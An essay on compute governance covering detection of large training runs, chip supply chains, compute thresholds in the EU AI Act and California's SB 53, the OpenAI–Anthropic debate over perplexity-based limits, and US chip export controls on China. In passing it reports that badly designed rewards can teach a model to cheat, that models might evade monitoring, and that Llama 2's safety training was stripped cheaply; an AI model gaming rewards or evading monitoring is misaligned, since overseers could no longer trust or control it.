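| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
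|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can its holder exclude others? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can anyone measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the ones for compute would have looked very different in 2012.

Large training runs are easier to detect than small ones because they need so many chips and so much power. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at 30% of its peak it performs 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time needs about 39,000 H100s. Nvidia's eight-chip server draws 10.2 kW, so the run would need about 50 MW before cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded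 100 MW in 2023. A site like that needs permits, a large grid connection and visible cooling equipment. By contrast, AlexNet was trained in a bedroom, and one H100 could repeat its training in under half an hour.

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, though. Most large ones also do work unrelated to AI, and a determined government could build one underground. Training across several sites, which Google already does, would make each site smaller and less conspicuous.

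Denying people access to chips is simple in principle, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and two users can't have the same computing time. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. But exclusion was hardly possible while researchers used the same cards as gamers, because keeping the GTX 580 out of laboratories would have meant keeping it out of computer shops. Regulators can now single out data-centre chips, which differ from gaming cards in their fast memory and above all in the links that join thousands of them. US export rules therefore made exceptions for consumer cards. This distinction is not permanent, since gaming cards keep getting faster and a Stanford group showed in 2013 that a fast network can turn them into a cluster.

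Measurement is the property I would mark down, were it not for the alternatives.

Outsiders can usually estimate a model's training compute to within a factor of a few, and nobody can measure talent or ideas nearly as well. But a chip's speed depends on the number format, and a law that counts operations treats a 4-bit multiplication like a 32-bit one. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that threshold takes 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers but only 50,000 with 8-bit numbers.

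### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A designer such as Nvidia sends its blueprint to a manufacturer, whose extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Memory makers ship high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip, to the same manufacturer, which joins it to the processor. The finished chips go into servers, mostly in data centres that rent them out. The table combines figures from Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, with Sastry and colleagues' account of the cloud market.

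| Step | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Manufacturing | TSMC (mostly in Taiwan) | Nearly all leading-edge AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the supply |
| Design | Nvidia, then Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Nvidia: about half of chips sold, over 66% of capacity in use (end of 2025) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Most of the market outside China |

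Design is the weakest of these choke points. Google built its first TPU in 15 months, and several other companies now have their own chips. But almost all of these companies depend on TSMC to make them, and TSMC depends on ASML, whose EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A new competitor to TSMC or ASML would need far longer than a new chip designer.

Huawei is the main exception. US export controls restrict its access to TSMC, so its Ascend chips, about 6% of AI chips sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain. Older lithography can also produce fairly advanced chips, with some loss of efficiency. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States each control part of the supply chain, so strict limits on chips require them to cooperate.

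### Reports, licences and conditions

The least intrusive tool is reporting, where developers tell the government about large training runs, or data centre owners report how many chips they have and where. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry that would record who owns each AI chip. Reports and registries do not restrict anyone by themselves, but other rules are hard to enforce without them.

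Cloud providers are well placed to check how customers use chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The cloud providers they rent from know who they are and how many chips they rent. A "know your customer" rule, like those for banks, would require a provider to verify a customer's identity before a very large job and report the job to a regulator. The provider could also demand the results of a safety audit first, and cut off a customer who broke the rules. Because providers make money by granting access, Sastry and colleagues prefer that regulators make the decisions and providers carry them out.

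Export licences apply at the point of sale. Sellers need permission to ship chips above a certain performance to certain countries. Governments have used this form of compute governance most, although buyers have found ways around it, including smuggling chips and renting them abroad.

### What a chip could prove

Engineers could also build some of the checking into the chips. To test whether an exported chip is still where the buyer said it would be, a server at a known place could send it a random message, which the chip would sign with a secret key and return. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the signal may have taken a detour. The test also fails if someone extracts the key.

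Checking what a chip has computed is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors could later compare these snapshots with the developer's record of its training runs. They would not have to examine every chip. If 5% of a company's chips had worked on an undeclared run, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

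A third design would limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Each step of training a model the size of GPT-3 produces 350 GB of gradients at 16 bits, and every group of chips has to send about twice that to the others. A rack of 72 GPUs with 400 Gbit/s each can send that much in 0.2 seconds. If the hardware restricted the whole rack to 100 Gbit/s, the exchange would take almost a minute. The rack could still run a finished model, but training one across many racks would become very slow. Methods like DiLoCo weaken this idea because they exchange data less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the average delay falls to about half a second per step.

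None of these proposals is ready for general use. Sastry and colleagues note that some still need fundamental research, and that any mechanism for switching chips off remotely creates a target for attackers.

### Thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model. Two are in force:

| Law | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. |
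| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Developers must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. |

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses California's figure. Biden's executive order also used it, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. With no comparable federal law, California's approach matters more than a state law normally would. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

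On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 exceed both.

Sara Hooker, who wrote about the hardware lottery, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. One of her examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperforms the older Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller, because Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama used about a fifth as much compute. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

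In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Leonie Koessler and Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 case for compute governance, defend a more modest use of compute thresholds as a first filter. The threshold would identify models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations of those models would then determine what the developer has to do. Compute suits this purpose because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts and can calculate it cheaply. Using a lot of it is also expensive, so most small developers would fall below the threshold.

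Much of Hooker's critique is compatible with using a compute threshold as a filter to select models for evaluation. Her argument is decisive against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger, but a filter only has to avoid missing dangerous models. An evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model that it misses may never be evaluated. That is a reason to set the threshold low and to worry about anything that lets capable models fall below it.

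### How a threshold ages

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Suppose lawmakers set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because models trained with that much compute have some dangerous ability. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same ability takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and about 4 × 10²³ after three. With a twofold yearly gain, it would take 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years, and with a sixfold gain, 5 × 10²².

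In the central case, the run takes about 140 H100s for 100 days, or 18 servers drawing less than 200 kW, compared with 3,900 chips and 5 MW for the original run. Chips also get cheaper. If each dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute every year, the lower price and the smaller number of chips together reduce the cost of a $10 million run to about $150,000 after three years. A developer can then reach the same ability with a run that is below the threshold and much harder to detect.

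Sastry and colleagues accept this but reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute. A regulator may be unable to track every model with abilities that were new three years ago, but it can still monitor the developers at the frontier, where new dangers should appear first. Society would then have some time to prepare before the same abilities became cheap.

This reply looked stronger in 2024 than it does now. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Grok 4 had used at least five times that much in 2025. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore miss leading models on the day of their release, before anyone imitates them with less compute. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said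 the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules.

Anthropic once called 10²⁶ a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic considers its training more efficient than theirs.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would impose costs on smaller developers and so favour rich laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure contradicts this estimate for its own models. The concern about small companies is reasonable, but limiting the threshold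 to large developers, or using a revenue test like California's, would address most of it.

### Capability added after training

Reasoning models pose a different problem for thresholds based on training compute. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including its reinforcement learning, so it falls under both thresholds in the table. It also does better when users let it make many attempts at each question, but training compute doesn't include the compute used for those attempts.

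Lawmakers could also count inference compute, but most inference is ordinary, harmless chatbot use, so the total is a poor measure of danger. The same number of operations might answer a million simple questions or go towards weeks of work on one hard question. Regulating developers instead of models avoids some of this difficulty, because a company's total research compute includes experiments, reinforcement learning and final training runs, however it divides the work.

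Some dangerous uses of AI need little compute at any stage. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a case in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. They conclude that compute governance can't address cases like these and that other policies are needed.

### Who uses the chips?

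A regulator who watches every AI chip will mostly be watching something other than the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates their use at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
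| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates the world's working total at about 16 million if chips take three months to install, which would make the five developers' share 38%. If installation takes six months, the total is 12 million and their share is about half. Part of the rest runs recommendation systems, which use the same kinds of chip as chatbots.

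A regulator therefore can't identify who is training a frontier model from chip counts alone. Even Epoch AI's ranges for Google and Meta are wide, because outsiders don't know how the companies divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other uses. Still, five organisations are few enough to inspect directly. The larger gap is in the other half of the chip supply, where a sixth developer could gather enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run while holding well under 1% of the world's total. Reports from cloud providers would help most there.

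### Perplexity instead of compute

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring the models themselves. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and its logarithm is the loss from the scaling laws. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token was 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76.

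Pachocki expects further unforeseen abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He also thinks AI could bring rapid advances in pre-training as early as 2027, too quickly for work on monitoring to keep up. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the proposal on 30 November. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to improve safety and security. Altman and Brockman argued that common limits would let developers be careful without falling behind.

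A clear advantage of limiting loss rather than compute is that developers can't avoid the limit by using better algorithms. A developer who reaches a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the usual compute is still subject to it. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, preferred perplexity for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, who led the first study of scaling laws for language models and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found it inadequate as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pre-training loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores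 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pre-training alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would test finished models, test directly whether they can evade monitoring, measure how much AI speeds up research, place outside auditors inside the companies, and require a delay before developers use a new model to build the next.

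The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki himself had listed the omission of reasoning as one of perplexity's weaknesses, and he never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan's table is strong evidence against a limit based only on loss, even though the capability scores come from tests with different settings. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports similar evidence from METR, which estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without an equal acceleration in measured capabilities.

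Perplexity is also harder to verify than compute, and ease of verification is the main advantage of governing hardware. An inspector can check a claim about compute against the number of chips, their running time and the electricity bill. A loss depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't see. To make losses verifiable, developers would have to agree on a secret test set and let someone else run it. Until they do, it is better to use compute to decide whom to inspect and measurements of the model to decide what it may do.

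### Who controls the controllers?

A government that can see and withhold compute gains power over companies, universities and, if the rules reach far enough, individuals. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, discuss this at length. Records of who computes what would attract spies and could expose trade secrets. Large companies might shape the rules to keep out competitors, and an authoritarian government could use the same controls to suppress dissent. The co-authors disagreed about which of the tools they described would be desirable.

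The main proposed safeguard is to regulate only industrial quantities of AI chips, leaving out consumer hardware and small projects, with governments reviewing the limits regularly. Another option is to require several parties to approve the riskiest training runs so that no single authority decides, though more vetoes would mean more delay and more people with access to secrets.

This safeguard works well while dangerous abilities require tens of thousands of chips. As algorithms improve, a government that wants to control a particular ability has to monitor ever smaller systems, first the largest data centres, then university clusters, and eventually perhaps 18 servers in a basement. At some point it must either accept that the ability has spread and prepare defences against it, or accept a degree of surveillance that the proposal was meant to rule out.

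## What have export controls on AI chips achieved?

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, in the largest attempt so far to influence AI through hardware. Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Even so, Amodei estimated in November 2026 that their models were generally only six to twelve months behind. The policy has changed direction several times:

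| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for fast AI chips sold to China |
| October 2023 | Wider definition of an AI chip, and licences for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, the "diffusion rule", which the government dropped in May |
| April 2025 | Licences required for Nvidia's H20, relaxed later in the year |
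| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the faster H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the US export controls on AI chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justifies the first of them by citing China's use of advanced computing for nuclear weapons, military planning and surveillance. Outsiders know little about how the controls have affected those uses, and nearly all the public evidence concerns commercial developers.

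### How a rule defines an AI chip

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it passed two tests together. The first measures arithmetic speed by a quantity that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The limit is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Exporters calculate the score from the chip's theoretical peak speed without sparsity. If the chip handles several number formats, they use the one that gives the highest score. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so multiplying speed by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score much by advertising a different format.

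The second test was whether the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The table applies both tests to five Nvidia chips, using the company's specifications. The last column matters for the 2023 rule.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP per mm² of chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 |
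| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 |

Nvidia's A100 exceeded the limit on arithmetic speed by only 4%, but the H100's speed was more than three times the limit. A slight slowdown would have been enough only for the A100. Instead, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. Both kept the full arithmetic speed of the originals.

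Slower links slow training less than slower arithmetic does. Suppose a group of H100s spends 10% of a training run waiting for data from one another. With H800s, the waiting takes 900/400 = 2.25 times as long, so the whole run takes 12.5% longer. The change affected only the direct links between GPUs, which developers mostly use inside a server, not the network between servers.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. The new definition dropped the link-speed test, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. (BIS told a commenter in the same document that it was keeping the test, but the new definition does not contain one.) BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is now restricted if its density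 is 5.92 or more.

The density test stops manufacturers from selling several small chips that together match a banned one, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. If Nvidia had cut the A100 into three equal chips, for example, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold. But each would have had a third of the area, so the density would still have been 6.0 and the rule would have covered them.

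A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS wanted to catch chips that fell below the old limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400 and its density of 2.9 is just under 3.2, so it met neither of the lower tier's two criteria. This time, staying under the limits greatly reduced performance. The H20's chip is the same size as the H100's but has 15% of its arithmetic speed.

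However, neither rule covered memory bandwidth, and the H20 has 4 TB/s, compared with the H100's 3.35 TB/s. Memory bandwidth limits a chip's speed when it generates text for a few users at a time, so by the roofline model the H20 should be about 20% faster than the H100 at this work. The H20 went on sale shortly before reasoning models made inference much more important.

### Reversals on memory, the H20 and the H200

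In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needed for its own AI chips. The same package added 140 organisations to a list of restricted buyers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

A month later, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the diffusion rule. It would have sorted the world's countries into tiers with different access to AI chips, and also covered the weights of some AI models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

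The Trump administration tightened the controls on China and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, and later that year it approved limited sales. Chinese regulators then told companies not to buy the H20. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, with 25% of the money going to the US government. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed a bill that would have given Congress a say in such decisions.

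The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is more than three times the limit that had stopped sales of the A100. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users.

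The policy did not restore Nvidia's business in China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by November 2026 the company had stopped selling licensed H200s there, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region between August and October.

### Chips for rent

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them. In the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there rented computing time to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule required a licence to export chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but left unclear whether this included renting out the chips' computing power. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing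 computing capacity as a service.

BIS (2026) reminded exporters in May that Chinese-headquartered companies needed licences wherever they were located. The rule of 19 November goes further. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that pool their resources count as one, and a data centre that later takes on such customers also needs permission. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to the four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies, and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

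A TPP of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,824 each. Running at 30% of their peak speed for 100 days, they could perform 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little over half of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024, and about 1/250 of what xAI used for Grok 4. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments and modest products, but not for a leading model unless they can combine many small sites. The clause on pooled data centres seems intended to stop them from doing so.

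Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule may also face legal challenges. BIS now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which contradicts its earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

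### Congress and Beijing

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was close to passing stricter controls. Party leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, and on 3 December they got the consent of the last committee chairman they needed. None of the three had become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
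| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and limit remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, then apply US controls abroad |

Eastland reports that negotiators softened the Match Act, which would now let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China if they have American permission. An earlier version banned such servicing. Nvidia's industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

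On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app, and that it exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect. China has few advanced chips to withhold, so it is trying to control knowledge and software, which are harder to contain than chips.

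### China's computing power

Epoch AI estimates that buyers smuggled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. At the time, OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million, and about 16 million were in operation worldwide. The figures for China do not include chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

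*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that argues for tighter controls, puts the American lead in AI supercomputing capacity at fivefold. IFP forecast that in 2026 American companies would produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300s, and Chinese companies the equivalent of 167,000. If American companies got three quarters of the first total and China got only its own chips, the United States would add about 31 times as much computing power as China (5.17 million / 0.167 million).

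| Scenario for 2026 | US gain relative to China's |
|---|---|
| Complete ban, no smuggling | 31 times |
| Ban, but 4% of American chips smuggled | 11 to 12 times |
| Legal sales of a half-speed B300, at Nvidia's old share of the Chinese market | 4 times |

Smuggling 4% of American output would reduce the lead by almost two thirds, because that share of the 6.89 million total is 276,000, more than China was expected to make itself. Enforcement therefore matters about as much as where the limit is set. The forecast predates the decision on the H200, so its scenarios show what each policy could do rather than what happened.

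### Huawei's output

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has less than half the processing performance that IFP expected the half-speed B300 to have. IFP also says that Huawei's software is prone to faults that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

Making enough AI chips was the harder problem for China. Its factories lacked access to the best lithography machines, and reportedly only 5% to 20% of the Ascend processors they made worked, compared with probably 60% to 80% of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. IFP estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 4% of American production. Every Ascend chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea, both of which Huawei had stockpiled before the controls tightened.

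In IFP's forecast, memory was the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. China made almost no high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and its expected output for 2026 would be enough for only 275,000 Huawei 910C chips, equivalent to about 55,000 Nvidia B300s.

Huawei seems to have done better than forecast. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, reports that the company shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. If each chip was as fast as a 910C, the 2026 shipments amount to about 114,000 B300-equivalents in six months, an annual rate of 229,000. The highest forecast that IFP cites for all of 2026 was 160,000.

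The comparison is imperfect because some of the chips may have been slower models and shipments can include stockpiled parts. But even at 229,000 a year, Huawei's output would be only about 3% of the forecast American total, so Huawei can double its production and still fall further behind in absolute terms.

### DeepSeek with fewer chips

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, convinced many people that the controls had failed. In its technical report, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

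V3 is weak evidence about the controls because the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023 and had the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of V3's total compute, each chip averaged about 340 trillion FLOP/s, or 34% of its 16-bit peak, which is normal, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers. The H800's slower links between chips did require extra engineering. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 multiprocessors on each chip to handle communication, which left about 15% fewer for arithmetic.

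It is also doubtful that scarcity made DeepSeek unusually efficient. V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and came out 21 months later. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, matching GPT-4 should have taken about a seventh as much compute by then. V3 was better than the original GPT-4 on most tests, so DeepSeek was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but any good developer could have achieved much of its saving by that date. American companies with far more chips have also become more efficient. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

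DeepSeek has described chips as its main constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that money had never been a problem for the company, but the embargo on advanced chips was. The December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to its using less training compute than the leading closed models.

### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months suggests that little has changed since, though he runs a competing AI company and has long supported export controls.

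A shortage of compute would produce a lag of roughly this size. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so a country with a fifth of the compute should be about a year behind. Chinese developers may do a little better than that because they can adopt published methods and rent chips abroad, and because some of them, according to American companies, train on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. But the controls may not have caused the lag. Chinese language models were already behind before October 2022, and nobody can observe how they would have developed with free access to chips.

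The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence, because it affects some companies much more than others. Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted more Blackwell chips to train a much larger successor to Kimi K3. Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell capacity in Indonesia, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

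Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing capacity, and that data centres in China could not replace it. Kimi K4 would then appear around mid-2027 instead of in January. A six-month delay is large compared with China's lag of six to twelve months, but it would widen that lag only if DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers were also delayed.

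Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), another leading developer, missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The new rule could delay the release into 2027. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets this model match others three or four times as large. If so, the shortage of compute did encourage a more efficient model, but as a substitute for the one Z.AI had wanted to release.

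### Did the controls help Huawei?

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to build chips it used to buy. One critic, writing in Townhall, voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and American companies lost business. He sees the same thing happening with Huawei. As early as 2023, BIS acknowledged that its rules might give Chinese suppliers an opportunity to fill gaps in the market.

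IFP replies that Huawei has never lacked customers. China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, and its regulators have blocked purchases of American chips when they wanted to create demand for Chinese ones. On this view, Huawei is limited by its manufacturing, so selling more Nvidia chips to China would hardly slow it down.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two policies as one. Controls on chips give Huawei more customers and a stronger reason to invest, while controls on lithography machines and memory limit how much it can make. The satellite comparison fits the first policy well but the second badly, because other countries could already build satellite parts, whereas only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines and China cannot buy them. As long as manufacturing is the bottleneck, the two policies together slow China down. If Chinese factories overcome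 it, the guaranteed market that the chip controls created will help Huawei grow faster.

So far, estimates of Chinese capacity, DeepSeek's statements and Moonshot's plans all suggest that the controls slowed China's access to computing power. Huawei's growth is too small to offset the loss. The longer-term effect on China's chip industry is much less certain, because the industry's output rose faster than IFP's sources expected.

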